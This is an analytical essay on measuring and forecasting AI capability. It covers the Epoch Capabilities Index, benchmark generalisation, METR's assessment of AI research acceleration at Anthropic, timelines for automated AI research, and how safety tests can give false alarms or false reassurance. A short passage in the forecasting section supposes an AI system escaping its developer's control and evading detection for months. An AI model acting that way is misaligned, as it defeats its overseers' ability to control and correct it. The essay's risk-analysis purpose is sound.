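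The index gives each model a single capability number, so an increase doesn't show whether capability has become wider or deeper. A developer can raise the number by training for more of the 59 benchmarks or by improving a skill that many of them require. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that the index may then overestimate their models' capability.

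### What one score leaves out

Separate scores for maths and software show some of the detail that an overall score leaves out. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates these scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating the model's capability from its results in one domain. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in maths and 164 in software, against 166 overall.

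If a maths benchmark and a software benchmark both had a difficulty of 167 and a slope of 0.21, Astra's six-point difference would mean an expected score of 65% on the maths and 35% on the software. Its general score would predict 45% on both.

Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so these values may shift slightly. They also carry considerable uncertainty. The 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, runs from 158.7 to 164.4, so Claude Fable 5.1's three-point lead over Astra in software could be due to chance. A pattern across many models is more convincing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better in software than their general scores predicted, and worse in maths. The maths gap may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their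 general scores.

These domain scores can't show whether maths or software has improved faster over the years, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They would still show a sudden jump by one model, or one company's models pulling ahead in a domain.

A general score can also combine gains and losses within one model. On its own index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra 7 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy rose only modestly. Giving fewer false answers to questions it can't answer is progress on one of the criteria for depth, but a test that counted only right answers would show little of it. On long office tasks, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse.

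### Whether correlated scores show one ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same domain and 0.68 for pairs in different domains. A correlation of 1 would mean two benchmarks rank the models identically.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which scores on different benchmarks would rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once.

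Two unrelated things can correlate simply because both increase over time, as shoe size and vocabulary do in children aged 5 to 15. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for a similar effect in 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. One common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. Removing the trend over time lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the margin of error on that drop includes zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar dominant factor in other data, where it correlated with model size.

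Zhu also predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The small improvement is evidence that a single number leaves out useful information, though the average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used decision-tree methods, which fitted the data less well. The average's success isn't evidence for the deep world, because it would also predict well if developers trained for everything at once.

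After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a weaker component that favoured agentic tasks (those in which a model uses tools over many steps) over vision and advanced maths. The five models that ranked highest on it were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the benefit apparently didn't carry over fully to maths. Epoch AI treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, partly because the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

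Training experiments can establish more than correlations can. In Ren and colleagues' study, maths training alone raised a mid-sized model's science score by 19 points. Maths and science must therefore draw on at least some of the same ability, although a frontier model might gain much less.

### Capability has no equal units

Claiming that progress is speeding up requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. If one student answers six out of ten maths questions correctly and another answers four, that is evidence that the first student is better at maths, but not that they are 50% better.

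The 50% time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. How large that gain looks depends on the scale. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one update added more than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it added 1.3 doublings, compared with 14 between a one-second horizon and Opus 4.5.

The ECI has the same problem, because the size of its units depends on the choice of the logistic curve. On that curve, going from 85% to 95% takes three times as much capability as going from 50% to 60%. On a straight line, both take the same amount. Lewis points out that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two fitted almost equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the data give little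 reason to prefer one set of units. Epoch AI nevertheless describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

Lewis applies this to the apparent acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and they separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. Giving reasoning tests to reasoning models may have biased the scale towards their strengths. WeirdML, which separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the new models may simply have been much better. But if the explanation is right, the spread of models' capability into reasoning tasks could look like faster general progress.

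Some comparisons don't depend on units, because they hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 tied on the rare Chinese sayings, but Gemini did far better on the new ones. An evaluator could compare generations the same way by finding a small new model that matches an old flagship on original problems, then testing both on newly altered ones. If the new model scored higher, that would be evidence that capability had deepened.

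### Training coverage or better generalisation

In *Line Goes Up?*, James Fodor (2025) argues that benchmark gains don't imply general gains, because developers design models to do well on benchmarks. Similarly, coaching people on parts of an IQ test raises their scores but makes the test a worse predictor of other results. Fodor also cites older results, such as GPT-4 answering 65% of public physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, models did about as well on the hardest questions as on the easier ones. But human experts' advantage over non-experts was twice as large on the hardest questions, which suggests that the models were answering in a different way.

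The general argument still holds, but one application of it is out of date. Fodor doubted that success on FrontierMath would show mathematical competence, because the benchmark checks numerical answers, which a model might guess, and not the reasoning behind them. Models have since written full proofs of open problems, and the proof checker Lean has verified every step of many of these proofs. This is strong evidence of competence in mathematics, but not in subjects where nobody can check the work this way.

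Fodor's concern about training for the test has grown into a broader explanation of progress, in which models improve because developers train them on more kinds of task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that building in these skills would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. The spending on these environments is some evidence that developers don't expect generalisation alone to supply these skills. But a company that wants to sell an Excel assistant this year has reason to train one even if a later model could learn the job unaided.

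In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) credit recent capability gains mainly to more computing for reinforcement learning. The extra training could add separate skills or strengthen general ones, so their account fits either explanation. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, mostly dismissed the idea that better training environments would push progress above its existing trend.

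Keeping a test's questions secret may not prevent developers from training models for it. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that developers now need only a description of the kind of problem, because they can pay for similar training data. Public descriptions of ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers came out before the models that do well on them, so those models' success is weaker evidence of generalisation than success on a kind of game that nobody had described would be.

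ARC-AGI-3 still provides some of the best evidence for the rival explanation, that models are getting better at generalising, because a model can't learn a new game's rules by practising on similar games. Once frontier models had worked out a game's mechanics, they generally played within the human range of efficiency. ARC Prize had expected that an AI might need far more exploration than a person to solve a game, as brute-force programs do.

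A model can also generalise in one way but not another. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) tested models on finding the shortest path through a map. The models performed well on new maps but consistently failed on longer paths. The range of the training data limited what they could do, and reinforcement learning made training more stable without extending those limits. This supports the coverage explanation for length but not for maps, and results from a controlled setting may not carry over to frontier models.

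The two explanations lead to different predictions about future models:

| Observation | If wider coverage drives progress | If better generalisation drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| Domains that improve | Mainly those with new training tasks | Also domains that no developer has targeted |
| Variant gaps on new, hard problems | Stay about the same in log-odds | Shrink |
| Scores on an unusual, undisclosed test | Lag behind the general index | Rise with the general index |
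| Training needed for a new skill | Stays about the same for each generation | Falls from one generation to the next |
| Effect of halting work on new training tasks | Progress slows quickly outside covered domains | Progress continues in many of those domains |

Epoch AI proposes the test in the third row, but outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual for a model whose training data they haven't seen. A developer could do better by leaving one subject out of the later training of several successive models and having outside experts test each model on that subject.

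Existing evidence supports both explanations in different areas. GPT-5 without reasoning improved on GPT-4o by about 70% on familiar chess positions but only 6% on novel ones, as the coverage explanation predicts. The new ideas in some of the 2026 proofs are consistent with better generalisation. But developers can give models vast amounts of automatically checked practice in mathematics, so the proofs are evidence of deeper capability within a well-covered domain. They provide little evidence about whether the skill transfers to research planning, where the same generation of models still did poorly.

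Coverage can also cause generalisation. The taxi model trained on randomly wandering routes formed a much better map than the ones trained only on efficient routes. In the same way, thousands of varied training tasks could teach a frontier model methods that work far beyond those tasks. The important measure is therefore how much new training each additional skill requires. If the number of accounting tasks needed to reach the same score falls from one generation to the next, earlier training is helping the model learn accounting; if the number stays the same, the skill still needs its full amount of new training. Developers could measure this in their own training runs, but outsiders can't.

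## Using the distinction in risk forecasts

Only some harms from AI require deep competence, so a model can be dangerous in one field and nearly harmless in another. A forecaster has to work out what each harm requires before choosing which measure of capability to extrapolate.

### What each harm requires

Finding known kinds of software flaw probably requires the least depth. Programmers have known about many of these flaws for decades, such as a program's failure to reject more input than it can store. A model capable only of template recall can search many programs for the same patterns, and automatic tests can often confirm a suspected flaw. Suppose 10,000 programs each contain one such flaw, the model finds it in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $1. One attempt per program would find about 200 flaws for $10,000, even though a benchmark score of 2% would look harmless.

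A large variant gap offers little reassurance here, because an attacker can choose targets that fit the familiar patterns. Breaking into a well-defended network is harder. Each step depends on what the intruder has just found, and the defenders may notice and respond, so the attack also requires coherence and some ability to deal with surprises.

Biological misuse depends heavily on practical know-how. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced laboratory worker does, and a beginner whose experiment fails may not know what to ask the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial comparing novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, with 153 participants in total. About 5% of those with models completed the core series of laboratory tasks, against about 7% of those without, a difference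 that could easily be chance. The group with models did slightly better on most individual tasks. A combined estimate put its success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no benefit.

The trial measured what people could do in the laboratory, which makes it much better evidence than a model's score on written biology questions. But it tested beginners with models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out that late-2026 models help beginners more, or that they help people who already have laboratory skills.

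Automating AI research requires judgement about which question to pursue and when to abandon a method. Models are good at parts of this work. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 directed experiments towards a fixed goal more efficiently than the best experts, but the older models in InnovationEval's main test produced no useful new method. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

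Speeding up research takes much less than replacing researchers. If AI does a share $f$ of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the work goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

When AI models do 90% of the work, it goes ten times as fast but would still stop without people. The remaining 10% may well require the deepest competence, such as choosing the research question.

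An AI system that operated for months without human help, perhaps after escaping its developer's control, would have to pay for computing, repair its own faults and avoid detection. If it had a 99% chance of getting through each day, it would have a 74% chance of lasting a month but less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. Running 100 copies would raise the chance that at least one lasted a year to about 92% if the copies failed independently, but they wouldn't. METR found that a model tends to fail the same tasks on every attempt, so a problem that stopped one copy would probably stop many others.

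| Harm | Evidence that should move a forecast a lot | Evidence that should move it little |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known kinds of software flaw | Confirmed flaws per dollar in software people use | Failure on problems altered to defeat familiar methods |
| Biological misuse | Trials of what people achieve in a laboratory with and without a model | Scores on written biology questions |
| Automating AI research | Blind expert grading of whole projects, including the choice of question | Scores on short programming tasks |
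| Long operation without help | Runs lasting weeks, with unplanned faults and active opposition | Many short tasks completed in separate sessions |

### From time horizons to dates

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of automated AI research. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

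The group's model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when this milestone would be reached. Each forecaster chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need and estimated how fast horizons were growing. The model used these figures to set the effective compute required, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms.

The required horizon is largely a guess. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Assuming a constant doubling time of four months, his estimate, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months ($4 \log_2 3$).

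By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had looked for alternatives to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon does. This doubt is partly about depth, because a model's horizon on clear, automatically scored tasks could grow to years while the model still couldn't tell what a user meant by a vague request.

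Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If uplift is now $U_0$, the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $U_A$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{U_A - 1}{U_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. They give 21 months, or May 2028.

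The current uplift is also uncertain. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR (2026) thinks this is probably too low, because the study missed many of the developers and tasks that would have gained most from AI. In April, Anthropic employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average. The wait would be 33 months with a starting value of 1.2 and 13 months with a value of 4. Staff estimates deserve caution. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

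A third method, which extrapolates AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. In August, the forecasters' overall median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentile dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to much earlier dates. The milestone requires AI systems so capable that a company would rather have them and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters all expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

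Their simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the latest estimate of how much AI is speeding up research, gives a median of February 2027. Several of the methods draw on data from one company, Anthropic, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it looks. If Anthropic's benchmarks or staff reports exaggerate progress, those forecasts will all be too early.

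The forecasters have been wrong in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The forecasters now infer a speed-up of that size from a METR investigation at Anthropic, which influenced their new forecast more than anything else.

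### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training and AI use. The main public measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

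EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

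METR guessed, without decisive evidence, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. If the causes multiply, an 80% share of a doubling is a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, which matches the AI Futures Project's figure.

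Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. AI working without human help had not yet made highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

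The scores of unreleased models continue the faster trend, so they don't fit the explanation that progress made a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support that explanation, with a step up at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

The measurement still can't show that capability has become deeper, because a combined index also rises when a developer trains for more kinds of task. "1.9 times as fast" is also accurate only if a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which Lewis disputes for the index that AECI adapts. In its study of an earlier acceleration, from 2024, Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is hard to verify. The same caution applies to Anthropic's figures, since METR's estimate covers only well-specified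 tasks.

METR may have had stronger evidence than it could publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic on the published scores but not the main reasons for thinking that AI caused the acceleration.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than growth in computing or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation,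 concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic stopped just short of that conclusion. Its August risk report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. By early November, Anthropic was saying in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

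METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

Cotra's reading fits METR's judgement that progress is about twice as fast, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The benchmark estimate is 1.9, and its confidence interval includes values above and below two. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR used an average over 19 months. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, and a faster baseline would give a lower ratio.

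Cotra also estimates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace without extra computing would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for their experiments. Suppose the rate of improvement depends on labour $L$ and experimental computing $C$ as

$$\text{rate} \propto L^{a} C^{1-a}.$$

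With $C$ fixed, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of $s$ requires $s^{1/a}$ times as much labour. Cotra takes $a = \tfrac12$, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The result depends heavily on $a$, which nobody has measured well. For a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms, the labour factor is about 21 when $a$ is 0.3, 6 when it is 0.5 and 4 when it is 0.7. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12, close to Cotra's figure, but METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had put little thought into their answers.

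A tenfold increase in effective labour would be an enormous change, and faster progress would bring many other risks forward. But people could still make the decisions that need the most judgement. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 requires models to take over those decisions too, and the published part of METR's assessment contains little evidence about when that will happen.

### Sceptics and later dates

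Naam takes the much shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google as a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He also argues that Anthropic should publish the kind of internal data that OpenAI has released, because the public can't check Anthropic's forecast that its pace of progress will double.

Results on judgement tasks are mixed. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is a noticeable improvement, though a change between two verbal grades is hard to extrapolate.

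Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, accepts that timelines have shortened but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, said 2047.

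These dates don't directly contradict the AI Futures Project's. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, the autumn's mathematical proofs and the latest models. Its milestone also covers every such occupation, including many with little training data and no automatic way to check the work, so slow progress in a single occupation would delay it. Even so, the AI Futures Project gives a substantial chance that AI will reach a similar milestone before 2028, outperforming top experts at virtually every task. The forecasters must disagree about how quickly research skill would spread to other work.

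Recent experience suggests that conservative forecasts of AI capabilities are not necessarily safe. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she judged that forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

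### How much the inputs change the date

A simple extrapolation shows which disagreements matter most. If the current horizon is $H$, the target is $T$ and the horizon doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{T}{H}.$$

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a current horizon of about a work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts a work week as 40 hours and a work year as 2,000, so growing from a week to a year takes $\log_2 50$, or 5.6, doublings. The table also shows the results if the true starting horizon is 33 times shorter, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data, and if horizons double only every seven months, as in METR's original analysis.

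| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 20 months (July 2028) | 40 months (March 2030) |
| 1.2 hours, 33 times shorter | 38 months (January 2030) | 75 months (February 2033) |

The dates count from November 2026. The date for the same target shifts by four and a half years, although every input comes from a published source. Naam's ratio applies to 80% horizons, while METR's headline figures are normally 50% horizons, so the lower row is only a rough test of how far messy work might delay the date.

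An error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date by the same amount however distant the target is. A longer doubling time lengthens the wait proportionally, so it delays distant targets more. The gap between benchmark tasks and real work matters far more than the timing errors that ErnestScribbler examined, which could multiply or divide horizons by 2.3 but would move the date by only about four months at the faster pace.

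The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the last. A reduction of 10% per doubling would shorten the most optimistic case from 20 months to 16 and the most pessimistic from 75 to 47. But Nguyen and Fithian showed that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for AI, so progress could also slow for a while. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes such dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products.

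A year-long horizon on well-specified tasks would not be enough to automate research, because models might still be unable to choose good questions. In that case, the formula would give the date of a less important event. But models may not need longer horizons to find known software flaws, so none of the dates in the table would be a reason to postpone safeguards.

### False alarms and false reassurance

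A safety test gives a false alarm if a model that couldn't cause the harm in practice passes because it was exposed to the test items. This can delay a useful model and make people less willing to act on the next warning. If a capable model fails because of poor elicitation, such as a tight token limit or a missing tool, the test gives false reassurance, which can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate protection.

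Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. With poor elicitation, their test detects the capability 60% of the time when it is present, and exposure makes the test sound a false alarm 20% of the time when it is absent. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 25\%.$$

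Without an alarm, the probability is still about 5%. If better elicitation raises detection to 95% and new problems reduce false alarms to 5%, the probability becomes 68% with an alarm and 0.6% without one. Both changes are necessary because new problems don't help a model that runs out of tokens, and more tokens can make it easier for a model to recall a stored answer.

When a model passes a risk test through recall, the result may or may not be a false alarm, depending on the harm. A model that finds a software flaw only because it remembers hundreds of similar ones can still find that flaw in other people's programs. In AI research, a remembered solution to a test project is much weaker evidence that the model could run the next project. A safety framework should therefore specify, for each harm, whether success through recall counts towards the threshold.

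For harms that require deep competence, frameworks could require developers to report how both the model and people score on original and altered problems. They could also require a serious attempt at elicitation, with ample reasoning time, the tools a real user would have and some additional training for the task. Someone other than the developer should try to raise the score, because a developer that wants to release its model has little incentive to prove it dangerous. The report should include results with and without expert hints, since a skilled attacker could supply them.

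Thresholds also need a rule for uncertain measurements. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it crosses a threshold of two only if the rule uses the upper end of the interval. A developer that chooses the rule after seeing the result can reach whichever conclusion it prefers. The upper end is the sensible choice for an early warning, because extra precautions usually do less harm than noticing the acceleration too late.

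Frameworks can't rely on one company's unpublished evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers internal agent use, how researchers spend their time, and research experiments, so outsiders can at least compare its claims with data. Where publication would help competitors, a framework could give an independent reviewer full access and let the developer redact technical details, but not the measurements used to decide whether a threshold has been crossed.
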